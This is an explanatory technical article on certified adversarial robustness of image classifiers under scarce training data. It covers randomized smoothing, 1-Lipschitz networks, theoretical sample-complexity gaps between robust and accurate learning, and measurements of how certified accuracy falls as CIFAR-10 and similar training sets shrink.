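# Certified robustness when training data is scarce

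## What does a robustness certificate promise, and where does training data enter?

A classifier has certified robustness when its prediction for a given input comes with a mathematical proof that no change to the input smaller than a stated size can alter the predicted class. Researchers have developed such proofs mainly for image classifiers, and they usually evaluate them on benchmarks with at least tens of thousands of labelled training images. Many people who would want the guarantee have far less data, such as a few hundred scans of a rare disease or five photographs of a new factory defect. The guarantee's usefulness to them depends on how the proof works and on which parts of it come from training.

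Robustness certificates address the threat of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person notices nothing, yet the classifier assigns them to a different class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, traces their discovery to two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues evaded support vector machines and neural networks with deliberately chosen changes to the input, and Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers. An attacker can compute adversarial examples with little computation by searching for the direction in which the classifier is most sensitive. They rarely occur by chance, because random noise of the same size rarely points in that direction.

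### Surviving known attacks versus having a proof

The best-known practical defence is adversarial training, in which an algorithm generates adversarial examples against the current network and the network learns to classify them correctly. This makes attacks harder, but the algorithm only approximates the worst possible attack, and the only way to test the finished network is to attack it again. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) pointed out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found no adversarial example. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had passed this kind of test.

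A certificate covers every change within its radius, including changes no one has thought of yet. The size of a change is its ℓ2 (Euclidean) norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with those values scaled from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1.0 allows one pixel to change by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

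The certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier confidently labels a malignant scan benign, the certificate guarantees that every input in the neighbourhood will also be labelled benign. Brau and colleagues stress this, and they also distinguish robustness from certifiability. A heavily trained network may be very hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because the distance to its boundary has a closed formula, but that distance may be tiny.

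### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a certifiable one. It starts from a base classifier, usually an ordinary neural network, and a noise level σ. To certify one image:

1. Make n copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of every copy.
2. Run the base classifier on each copy and count the votes. The class with the most votes is the prediction of the smoothed classifier.
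3. Estimate p_A, the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy this top class. The observed share of votes may flatter the classifier by luck, so compute a lower confidence bound instead, a number that the true p_A exceeds with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound is no greater than one half, abstain. Otherwise return the class and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with the bound in place of p_A.

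Φ(z), the standard normal distribution function, is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 1.28 and 0.99 into 2.33. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each input to pick the candidate class and a separate 100,000 to bound its probability. They set α, the allowed probability of error, to 0.001, so at most one certificate in a thousand should be wrong, on average.

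For an image with σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.90, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. This allows a single pixel to change by about 82 of its 255 levels. At the same σ, the radius is 0.58 when p_A is 0.99 and 0.06 when p_A is 0.60.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Suppose an attacker shifts the image by δ. The cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and some copies now land where the base classifier gives a different answer. The proof assumes only that the base classifier returned the top class on a fraction p_A of the original cloud, so the guarantee must hold even for the worst classifier that fits this assumption. Cohen and colleagues showed that this worst classifier divides the space by a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The top class then keeps a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. This probability stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖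 is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example above, a shift of 0.2 still leaves the top class at least 68% of the vote, but a shift of 0.32 could reduce it to half.

The theorem assumes nothing about how the base classifier was trained, so certificates for a network trained on fifty images are as valid as those for a network trained on fifty thousand. A small training set matters because it can change the classifier's votes. It can lower p_A, which shrinks the radius, or push p_A below one half, which makes the procedure abstain. Or it can make the wrong class win, in which case the certificate covers a wrong prediction. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p_A and σ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, so a better proof of the same kind could not make up the loss.

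### Why an ordinary network fails under noise

Smoothing can in principle use any base classifier, but an ordinary network gives almost useless certificates because the noise is much larger than the changes it guards against. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 on each number typically has a total length of about 14, more than forty times the radius of 0.32 in the example. Noisy pictures therefore hardly overlap with natural ones, and a network trained only on natural pictures has not been trained to label them.

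In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed an unmodified standard CIFAR-10 network. Only 7% of test images were both correctly classified and certified at radius 0.25. The smoothed network's accuracy on unaltered images was 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

One fix is to train the base classifier on noisy images. Each time the training program uses a picture, it adds fresh Gaussian noise at the level that certification will use later. In the comparison by Salman and colleagues, a network trained this way certified 59% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.25. The program can generate unlimited noise, but noisy copies of one cat picture add no information about what other cats look like.

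The other repair leaves the classifier unchanged and places a denoiser in front of it, a second network that removes the noise before the classifier receives the picture. *Denoised smoothing*, Salman's blog post for Microsoft, gives an example with six noisy copies of a picture of an elephant. An off-the-shelf classifier labels four of them "cup", so "cup" wins the vote. With a denoiser in front, the same classifier labels four of the six "elephant". Denoised smoothing treats the denoiser and the classifier together as the base classifier. The certificate applies to the vote over the pair's outputs, while the original classifier on its own remains as fragile as before.

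On CIFAR-10, adding a denoiser worked almost as well as retraining when the denoiser could be tuned with the classifier's gradients, reaching 56% certified accuracy at radius 0.25. When Salman and colleagues treated the classifier as a black box and tuned the denoiser on substitute networks, they reached 45%. The gap between denoising and retraining was wider on ImageNet, a far larger benchmark with a thousand classes. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy there was 4% for the plain network, 31% and 33% with the two kinds of denoiser, and 52% for a network trained with noise.

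### A certificate without noise

A second family of certificates uses 1-Lipschitz networks instead of votes. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the distance between the outputs for any two inputs is at most the distance between the inputs. The output is a list of scores, one for each class, and the highest score determines the prediction. To change the prediction, an attacker has to close the margin between the two highest scores. The certified radius is that margin divided by √2.

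The √2 appears because one shift can lower the winning score and raise its rival's at the same time. If the list of scores moves by a distance d, the margin shrinks most when the winning score falls by d/√2 and the rival's rises by d/√2, a total of √2 times d. With scores of 1.20 and 0.75, the margin is 0.45 and the radius is 0.45/√2, or about 0.32, the same as in the smoothing example.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this relation between margin and Lipschitz constant to certify large networks. If a network's constant is L rather than 1, the certified radius is also divided by L. Ordinary networks have such a constant, but multiplying the constants of the layers usually gives a very large bound on it and hence a negligible radius. Designers therefore build each layer to be 1-Lipschitz, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz, and train the network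 to produce wide margins.

The resulting guarantee is deterministic, so it has no error rate α, and it takes one run of the network, where smoothing needs thousands. Researchers disagree about which family is ahead, partly because they value different things. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) calls Lipschitz networks the most practical method with guarantees because they need less computation. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) considers smoothing the strongest certification method. Training data plays the same part in both. The Lipschitz proof holds for any weights that satisfy the constraint, but the network has to learn from examples to give new images a wide margin in favour of the right class.

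### Certified accuracy and the accuracy–radius curve

A certified radius describes one input, so researchers describe a whole classifier by its certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that it labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. A misclassified input counts as a failure however large its radius, and so does an abstention. Plotting certified accuracy against r gives the accuracy–radius curve. The curve never rises as r grows, and its value at r = 0 is the certified classifier's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

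Cohen and colleagues reported these curves for CIFAR-10 at four noise levels, each with its own base classifier trained on the full training set (certified accuracy in %):

| σ | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

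As the first column shows, certified accuracy starts lower when there is more noise, because heavy noise destroys detail that the classifier needs. More noise also allows certification at larger radii, because σ multiplies the radius. The ranking of the noise levels therefore changes with the radius. At radius 0.25 the two lowest noise levels are nearly equal, at 1.0 the two highest are tied, and at 1.5 only σ = 1.00 still certifies more than a tenth of the test images.

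A single average can hide the errors that come with more noise. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports two averages for CIFAR-10 classifiers as the noise level σ increases. The mean certified radius over correctly classified images rises from 0.34 to 1.80. The mean over all images, counting each error as zero, rises to about 0.5 and then falls to 0.32. A reader who saw only the first average would conclude that more noise is always better.

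Many published tables list the best result at each radius, picked from several noise levels, so one row combines results from several classifiers, and no single classifier achieves them all. In Salman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for the better-informed denoiser, the entry at radius 0.25 comes from a classifier with 72% accuracy on unaltered images, and the entry at radius 1.25 comes from one with 42%.

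### Two meanings of "few samples"

In this literature, "samples" can mean training images or the noisy copies used to certify one input, and papers on "sample efficiency" often concern the noisy copies. For Cohen and colleagues, 100,000 noisy copies took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. Making more copies only takes more computing time, whereas additional training images have to be obtained from another source.

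The number of draws imposes a ceiling on the radius. Suppose that all n copies vote for the same class. Even then p_A might be slightly below 1, and the best lower bound at error rate α is α^(1/n). The largest radius that n draws can certify is therefore R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The table gives this ceiling for α = 0.001, along with the radius for an image on which exactly 90% of the copies vote for the top class:

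| Noise draws n | Ceiling | Ceiling at σ = 0.25 | Radius with 90% of votes, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ | 0.95 | 0.32 |

With fewer than ten draws, even a unanimous vote certifies nothing at this error rate. With many draws, the ceiling on the radius rises very slowly, and raising it from 3.8σ to 4σ takes more than twice as many draws. The ceiling also explains the abrupt zeros in the CIFAR-10 results above. At σ = 0.25 and 100,000 draws, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95, so certified accuracy falls from 25% at radius 0.75 to zero at 1.0. Voráček attributes the sharp drop at the end of published curves to this limit of the confidence interval, and a lack of training images does not cause it.

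For most images, a moderate cut in draws does limited harm. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) reports that going from 10,000 draws to 1,000 lowered the average CIFAR-10 radius by only about 20% at every noise level tested. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the same analysis to models that process images and text together, since the certification procedure is the same for them. Voráček adapts the number of draws to the input. If the first ten votes already show that an image cannot be certified at the desired radius, the other 99,990 draws are unnecessary.

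More draws bring the lower bound closer to the true p_A but never above it. If scarce training data has left an image with p_A = 0.60, its radius at σ = 0.25 stays at or below 0.06, however many draws are taken. Draws can also be scarce when training data is not. When Salman and colleagues certified four commercial image-recognition services, they could afford only 100 draws per image, although one of their denoisers had been trained on all of ImageNet.

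### Which part is short of data?

A certified system often consists of several parts with different histories, so "trained on 1% of the data" means little until one knows which part it refers to. The training budget can restrict:

- the classifier itself, when someone trains it from scratch on a small set, with noise or with a Lipschitz constraint;
- the denoiser, when the classifier is a finished product. *DE-CROP* (2022) deals with this situation: a pretrained classifier and only a limited set of images for training the denoiser;
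- an adapter or a prompt, meaning a small set of added weights or a learned piece of input that adjusts a large pretrained model while its own weights stay fixed;
- the labelled examples of a new class, perhaps one or five, when the system has otherwise had ample training.

Of these cases, the classifier trained from scratch is the most severe, because it has only the scarce data to learn from. A denoiser trained on few images is placed in front of a classifier that may have been trained on all of them, and an adapter builds on the large model's earlier training.

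Scarce labels are also a different problem from scarce images. Training a classifier in the usual way requires a label for each image, but a denoiser can be trained without human labels. In the simplest method of Salman and colleagues, the denoiser learns to reconstruct a clean image from a noisy one, which requires only images. In their better-performing method, the target is the class that the pretrained classifier assigns to the clean image. Using the true labels instead gave about the same results. Someone with a finished classifier and a large archive of unlabelled scans can therefore train a denoiser despite the shortage of labels. The problem is harder for someone who has only two hundred scans, even if experts have labelled all of them.

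## Why does learning a robust classifier take more examples than learning an accurate one?

A robust classifier must correctly label not only new images, as an accurate one does, but also every altered version of each image within the chosen radius. A learner's sample complexity is the number n of training examples it needs to reach a given error rate. In some simple settings, researchers have calculated this number for both goals and proved that robustness takes far more examples, whatever the training method.

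### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

The best-known calculation is in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Each example is a list of d numbers from one of two equally likely classes, +1 and −1, whose centres are an unknown vector θ and its negative, −θ. The example equals its class centre plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s on every coordinate. The length of θ is √d, so a typical coordinate has size 1, and s is at most a constant times d^(1/4). The attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε, which is a limit in the ℓ∞ norm.

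In this model, a single labelled example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier. The learner uses the example's coordinates as weights, reversing their signs if the label is −1, and classifies a new input by the sign of the weighted sum of its coordinates. With high probability, the error rate is at most 1%.

Averaging on the order of ε²√d examples is enough to learn a robust classifier when ε is at most 1/4. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, any algorithm's classifier has an expected robust error of almost one half. One example is still enough if the attacker is very weak, with ε below about d^(−1/4)/4.

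Suppose, for example, that d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, s = 5 and ε = 0.25. In any one coordinate the noise is five times the signal, so a classifier built from one example has the wrong sign on 42% of its weights, but it is still more than 99.99% accurate on unaltered inputs. The noise in a new input is unrelated to the errors in the weights, so its effects largely cancel over 10,000 coordinates, and the small majority of weights with the correct sign determines the prediction.

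The attacker prevents this cancellation by pushing each coordinate by 0.25 against the sign of its weight, whether that sign is right or wrong. Each push lowers the score by 0.25 times the size of the weight, so the reductions add up over all 10,000 coordinates. The table gives approximate values, with the weight vector scaled to length 1 and positive scores favouring the right class. The score has a standard deviation of 5 across inputs.

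| Examples averaged | Weights with the wrong sign | Mean score | Reduction by the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 19.6 | 19.9 | 47% |
| 2 | 39% | 27.2 | 20.0 | 93% |
| 4 | 34% | 37.1 | 20.0 | over 99.9% |

Averaging brings the weights closer to θ, which raises the score, while the total amount by which the attacker can lower it hardly changes. The difference between needing one example and needing three or four is small here, but it grows with the dimension. With d = 100 million and s = 50, one example still gives over 99.99% accuracy, but reaching 99% robust accuracy takes about 117 examples.

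Certified radii are usually ℓ2 distances, so the choice of norm matters. A change of 0.25 in each of 10,000 coordinates has an ℓ2 length of 25. A classifier that withstands every ℓ2 change of length 25 also withstands all of these changes, so it needs at least as many examples as a classifier that withstands only these. For an ℓ2 radius of 5, the classifier built from one example would still be right about 99.8% of the time. In this model, robustness takes more examples only when the ℓ2 radius is a sizeable fraction of the distance between the classes.

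### Why a better algorithm does not help

The lower bound holds for any learning algorithm. To prove it, Schmidt and colleagues draw each coordinate of θ from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is the average of the examples (with signs reversed for class −1), multiplied by n/(s² + n). Given only the training data, a new example of class +1 follows a Gaussian distribution centred on this estimate, and a new example of class −1 follows a Gaussian with the same covariance centred on the estimate's negative.

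An attacker who has the same training data can subtract the estimate from every example of class +1 and add it to every example of class −1. The two classes then have the same centre and shape, so no rule can tell them apart better than chance.

The attacker can do this whenever no coordinate of the estimate exceeds ε. For small n, a typical coordinate has size √n/s, and the largest of d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times that. The largest stays below ε as long as n is less than about ε²s²/(2 log d). Since s² is proportional to √d, this bound is proportional to ε²√d / log d. The attack uses one fixed change per class that doesn't depend on the classifier, so it works against every classifier trained on those examples.

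### Binary data removes the gap

Schmidt and colleagues then changed the data so that every coordinate is +1 or −1. In this Bernoulli model, the two classes correspond to opposite corners of a d-dimensional cube. Each coordinate of an example matches its class's corner with probability ½ + τ, where τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). If that constant is 1 and d = 10,000, that probability is at least 60%.

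As before, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, and a linear classifier needs on the order of √d examples, up to logarithmic factors, to withstand changes comparable to τ. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to be robust as well.

The researchers found the same effect on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are nearly black and white. When they built rounding into the first layer, the network needed significantly fewer examples to become robust. On CIFAR-10, the same layer made no significant difference, as one would expect for colour photographs. The number of extra examples that robustness requires therefore depends on the data and on what the designer already knows about them. Schmidt and colleagues note that the Gaussian bound might not apply to real images if their noise is smaller or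 if the learner has prior information about θ.

Experiments suggest that robustness also takes more examples than accuracy for at least some real images. On SVHN, which contains more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy on unaltered images stopped improving with far fewer training examples than accuracy under attack did, though accuracy under attack is only an estimate of robustness.

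### An exponential gap

In the Gaussian model, the gap grows with the square root of the dimension. Prach and Lampert constructed problems in which it grows exponentially. Their Theorem 1 states that for every training-set size n there is a family of two-class problems with these properties:

1. Each problem has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
2. A learning algorithm exists that finds a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy on every problem in the family.
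3. Any learning algorithm whatsoever achieves less than 51% robust accuracy, on average over the problems and the training sets.

Each input has d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 features. The first d − 1 features are large, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, so together they pick a corner of a cube. A function assigns a label to every corner, and the family contains one problem for each possible function. The last feature is +t for one label and −t for the other, where t is tiny.

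The robust classifier ignores the tiny feature, rounds the large ones to +1 or −1, and looks up the label of the resulting corner. A change shorter than 1 can't flip the sign of a large feature, so the classifier's answer stays right under any such change. The accurate classifier uses only the sign of the tiny feature, which takes no training.

For the third property, suppose an attacker sets the tiny feature to zero, which takes a change of length t. The classifier must then predict the label from the corner alone. If the training set contained that corner, the learner may have stored its label. If not, exactly half of the functions that fit the training data assign the corner +1, so the labels of the other corners carry no information about it and the classifier is right half the time.

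With n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, d is 23 and the cube has 2²² corners, or about 4.19 million. The training set contains at most 1.2% of them. If the learner gets all of these right and half of the rest, its average robust accuracy is at most about 50.6%. A learner that memorized every corner it saw would need about 6.75 million examples to reach 90%, and each additional large feature would double that number.

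The average is over all possible functions, and almost all of them have no pattern. If the label followed a simple rule, such as the majority sign of the large features, a suitable learner could find it from far fewer examples. Ordinary learning is easy only because the construction puts the label into a single feature. The theorem proves that a gap between robust and ordinary learning can exist, but finding out whether photographs have one requires data.

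### Exponentially many examples are also enough

In Theorem 2, Prach and Lampert give an upper bound on the number of training examples needed for robust accuracy. Suppose that all inputs lie in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and that some classifier is perfectly robust to ℓ∞ changes of up to m. Then 37 × ⌈1/m⌉^d training examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy at radius m/2, where ⌈1/m⌉ is 1/m rounded up. The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, achieves this accuracy.

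The perfect classifier assigns the same label to everything within distance m of a data point, so two points of different classes must be at least 2m apart. If a test point has a training example within m of it, that example therefore has the right label. Moving the test point by less than m/2 leaves this example closer than 1.5m and every example of another class farther than 1.5m, so the nearest example still has the right label. The proof therefore needs a training example within m of almost every test point. Prach and Lampert divide the cube into boxes of side m and show that, with 37 training examples per box on average, at most 1% of test points fall into a box with no training example.

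This classifier also supplies a certificate. If the nearest example of the predicted class is at distance a and the nearest example of any other class is at distance b, no change smaller than (b − a)/2 can alter the prediction.

For d = 23, the method needs about 310 million examples when m = 1/2 and about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ when m = 1/4, which makes it useless in practice. Photographs do not fill the space of all possible pixel values, so the relevant dimension is smaller than the number of pixels. Prach and Lampert estimated an effective dimension of about 28 from how quickly nearest-neighbour distances shrink as CIFAR-10 grows. Even so, they calculated that bringing the nearest neighbour to a distance of about 1 would take more than 10³¹ images.

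### Do photographs hide labels in tiny features?

To test whether CIFAR-10 resembles their construction, Prach and Lampert split its images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 components, one for each number in an image. They kept only selected components, converted the result back into images, and used these to train a standard network for ordinary accuracy and a 1-Lipschitz network for certified accuracy at radius 36/255, or about 0.14.

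| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary test accuracy | Certified test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| all | 100% | 94% | 62% |

Removing the first 512 components leaves the images with about 2% of their variance. A standard network still labels 85% of them correctly, but the robust network does no better than guessing. Even the last 1,024 components, with 0.02% of the variance, allow 39% ordinary accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. CIFAR-10 therefore contains faint features that reveal the label, and a small change to the image can overwrite them.

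Combining components 1–16 with components 513–3072 most closely matches the theorem's setting, because it gives large features and tiny ones with none in between. Adding the tiny features to the 16 large ones doubles ordinary accuracy, from 43% to 86%, but raises certified accuracy only from 31% to 35%.

In the theorem, the large features determine the label completely, so a perfect robust classifier exists and the only obstacle is too little data. Nobody knows whether 16 principal components determine what a photograph shows. A robust network can fit them almost perfectly on the training images (97% certified accuracy without data augmentation), but its failure on test images could be due to too few examples or too little information in the components. Components 17–512 also have no counterpart in the theorem, and they account for most of the difference between 31% and 61%. The experiment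 is good evidence that robustness rules out features that ordinary networks use, but it does not show that learning from the remaining features takes exponentially many images.

### The radius requested and the margin available

The two classes in the Gaussian model overlap slightly, but many real image classes do not. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) examines whether robust learning still needs extra examples when the classes are fully separated. For linear classifiers, this depends on how much of the gap between the classes the certified radius must cover.

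Suppose first that the requested radius r equals the full margin, the largest distance that a flat boundary can keep from both classes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed data for which every algorithm trained on n examples in d dimensions has an expected robust error of at least a constant times d/n, while a standard maximum-margin classifier has an ordinary error on the order of 1/n. Many boundaries separate the classes perfectly, but only one keeps the full distance from both. The learner needs examples at the very edges of the classes to find it, and the number it needs grows with the dimension.

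If the classes are separated by a margin larger than r, the bound on the number of examples needed no longer depends on the dimension. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave an algorithm that attacks each training example in turn and corrects the weights whenever the attack succeeds. Its expected robust error is at most on the order of (Δ/γ)²/n, where γ is the margin minus r and Δ is the diameter of the data. For ℓ2 changes, ignoring the small effect of r on Δ, the number of examples that guarantees a given error is four times as large when r is half the margin as when r = 0, and a hundred times as large when r is 90% of the margin.

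Prach and Lampert's problems are hard even though the requested radius t is far smaller than the radius of 1 that their ideal classifier withstands. The two results are compatible because that ideal classifier is generally not linear. The linear classifier that uses the tiny feature has a margin of only t, which is no larger than the requested radius.

A radius larger than the data can support produces a stranger effect. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, analysed adversarial training of a linear classifier on two Gaussian classes and found three regimes:

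- With a weak attacker, more data always lowers the test loss.
- With an attacker slightly weaker than the signal, the loss falls, rises and then falls again as the training set grows. The rising stretch becomes arbitrarily long as the attacker's strength approaches that of the signal.
- With an attacker at least as strong as the signal, more data raises the loss, except possibly at the very start.

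In Min and colleagues' model, robust training gives a coordinate a non-zero weight only if its estimated class mean is larger than ε. When the true mean is smaller than ε, the estimate from a small training set may still exceed ε by chance, so the classifier keeps a weight that helps on unaltered inputs. A large training set gives an accurate estimate, and the weight drops to zero. They measured the loss on unaltered test data, so their result does not imply that fewer images give better certificates.

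### The worst case costs no more

Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict all of this. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proved that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, when each faces its worst possible data. Slightly earlier, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) independently proved this for the case in which some classifier in the class is perfectly robust.

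Their results use the VC dimension of a class of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, it is d + 1. When a perfect robust classifier exists, the number of examples needed for a robust error of at most e is proportional to the VC dimension divided by e, plus a term that depends on the permitted chance of failure. The same formula holds for ordinary learning.

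The theorems do not contradict each other, because they concern different data. The 2026 bounds compare the hardest data for robust learning with the hardest data for ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues fixed one kind of data, on which ordinary learning is much easier than in its worst case. In Prach and Lampert's construction, ordinary learning is easy only because of a tiny feature that a robust classifier cannot use. Without that feature, ordinary learning would also need millions of examples, since the class of all functions on 2²² corners has a VC dimension of about 4.19 million. Photographs are also far from the worst case for ordinary learning, so the comparison for specific data is more relevant to image classifiers.

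The 2026 proofs use a technique that may be useful in practice. For some classes, ordinary adversarial training can fail however many examples it has, even when the VC dimension is 1. Both papers avoid this by bagging, which means training many classifiers on random subsets of the data and taking a majority vote. An attacker can usually tailor a change to one classifier, but to defeat the vote it must find a single change that fools at least half of them. Training many classifiers takes more computation. Montasser proved that, for some classes, any method built on such robustly trained classifiers needs a number of them that grows exponentially with the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave using the idea to improve adversarial training to future work.

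### From robust to certified

Any limit on robust accuracy also limits certified accuracy at the same radius, because every input that counts towards certified accuracy is also robust, apart from the small error rate α in randomized smoothing. On Prach and Lampert's problems with 50,000 examples, no certification method could average much more than 50.6% at a radius of t or above.

The encouraging results carry over less easily to certification. Montasser's theorem, for example, bounds the share of inputs on which an attack could succeed, but does not give a radius for any particular input. A certificate also has to cover every possible change, which can require more training examples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes classes of classifiers for which resisting all but a small fraction of changes takes no more examples than ordinary learning, while resisting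 every change takes many more.

Certification can also understate a classifier's robustness. A 1-Lipschitz network can be robust on inputs whose margins are too small to certify, and randomized smoothing certifies a smaller radius because the number of noise draws is limited. Suppose a base classifier uses only the tiny feature, with t = 0.01, and the smoothing noise is σ = 0.25. A noisy copy then keeps the right sign with probability p_A = Φ(0.04), or 51.6%, and the formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives a radius of exactly 0.01, the true distance to the boundary. With 100,000 draws and α = 0.001, the lower confidence bound on p_A is typically about 51.1%, which reduces the certified radius to about 0.007.

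## How fast does certified accuracy fall as the training set shrinks, and is overfitting the cause?

The theorems show that robust learning can take far more examples than accurate learning, but they give no figure for photographs. To measure the effect on real images, Prach and Lampert trained certified classifiers on smaller and smaller subsets of three standard image datasets and recorded how much certified accuracy fell with each reduction.

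### Ten halvings at constant compute

*Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks* (Prach, 2025) plots results for CIFAR-10, MNIST and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. MNIST has 60,000 training images and the other two have 50,000 each. The plots run from the full training sets down to about a thousandth of the images, which is ten halvings and leaves 58 images for MNIST and 48 for each of the other two.

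With fewer images, each epoch (one pass through the data) is shorter, so a network normally gets less training too. To separate the two effects, Prach and Lampert increased the number of epochs by the same factor as they reduced the number of images. Their 1-Lipschitz networks usually train for 3,000 epochs on the full CIFAR-10 set, or 150 million image views, counting repeats. With only 48 images, reaching that total takes about 3 million epochs.

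They compared four kinds of network on CIFAR-10:

- a 1-Lipschitz convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters and so starts out with the knowledge that neighbouring pixels belong together;
- a 1-Lipschitz fully connected network with eight layers, which has no such knowledge;
- a smoothed classifier with noise level σ = 1/8, whose base classifier is an ordinary convolutional network trained on noisy images;
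- an ordinary convolutional network with no certificate, for comparison.

The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-100 used the two 1-Lipschitz networks. All certified results are for a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. To certify an image at this radius, a 1-Lipschitz network has to score the correct class about 0.2 higher than the next-highest class. The smoothed classifier needs a top-class probability of about 87%.

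The smoothing results are estimates, not certificates, because Prach and Lampert put the observed vote shares from 1,000 noise draws into the radius formula without taking a lower confidence bound. An image with 880 votes for the right class therefore counts as robust in their plots, while a certificate with an error rate of 0.001 would require a little over 900. Omitting the bound raises the smoothing curve slightly and does not affect the 1-Lipschitz curves.

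### About five points per halving

On the full CIFAR-10 set, ordinary accuracy is 94% and certified accuracy is 62%. Prach and Lampert found that each halving of the training set lowers certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points, whether it removes 25,000 images or 500.

Going from 100% of the data to 1% takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 halvings, so at 5 points per halving, certified accuracy should fall by about 33 points. In the table, the first row is the measured result and the other rows apply the 5-point rule to it.

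| Share of CIFAR-10 | Images | Images per class | Halvings | Certified accuracy at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 62% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 2,500 | 1 | 57% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 500 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 250 | 4.3 | 40% |
| 1% | 500 | 50 | 6.6 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 5 | 10 | 12% |

The lower rows are sensitive to the exact slope. "About 5" could mean 4 or 6 points per halving, so cutting the training set to 1% of its size, which takes 6.6 halvings, could lower certified accuracy by anywhere from 27 to 40 points. Even a 27-point drop is more than two fifths of the original certified accuracy.

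Losing a given number of images lowers certified accuracy less when the training set is large. Cutting a set of CIFAR-10-like images from 50,000 to 5,000 lowers it by about 17 points. Labelling another 500 images when there are only 500 to start with raises it as much as adding 25,000 to a set of 25,000.

### Where the straight line bends

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 need not fall below 10%, even without training data. A classifier that gives every image the same class is right one time in ten, and its certified radius is unlimited because its answer never changes. The straight line, which drops 5 points per halving, is already down to 12% at 50 images and would eventually reach zero. If the curve instead levels off as it approaches 10%, the projections for the smallest training sets are somewhat too low.

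The floor is clearer on CIFAR-100, where the curve starts out almost flat. The smallest training set has 48 images for 100 classes, so at least 52 classes have no examples. The rule of 5 points per halving also cannot hold over the whole range, because certified accuracy is only around 30% with all 50,000 images, and ten halvings at 5 points each would lower it by 50 points.

The MNIST curve flattens at the other end, near the top, because few test images are left to certify. A change of length 0.14 is also small for digits that are nearly black and white. The plotted values lie between roughly 70% and 100%, so halving the training set ten times lowers certified accuracy by about 30 points at most.

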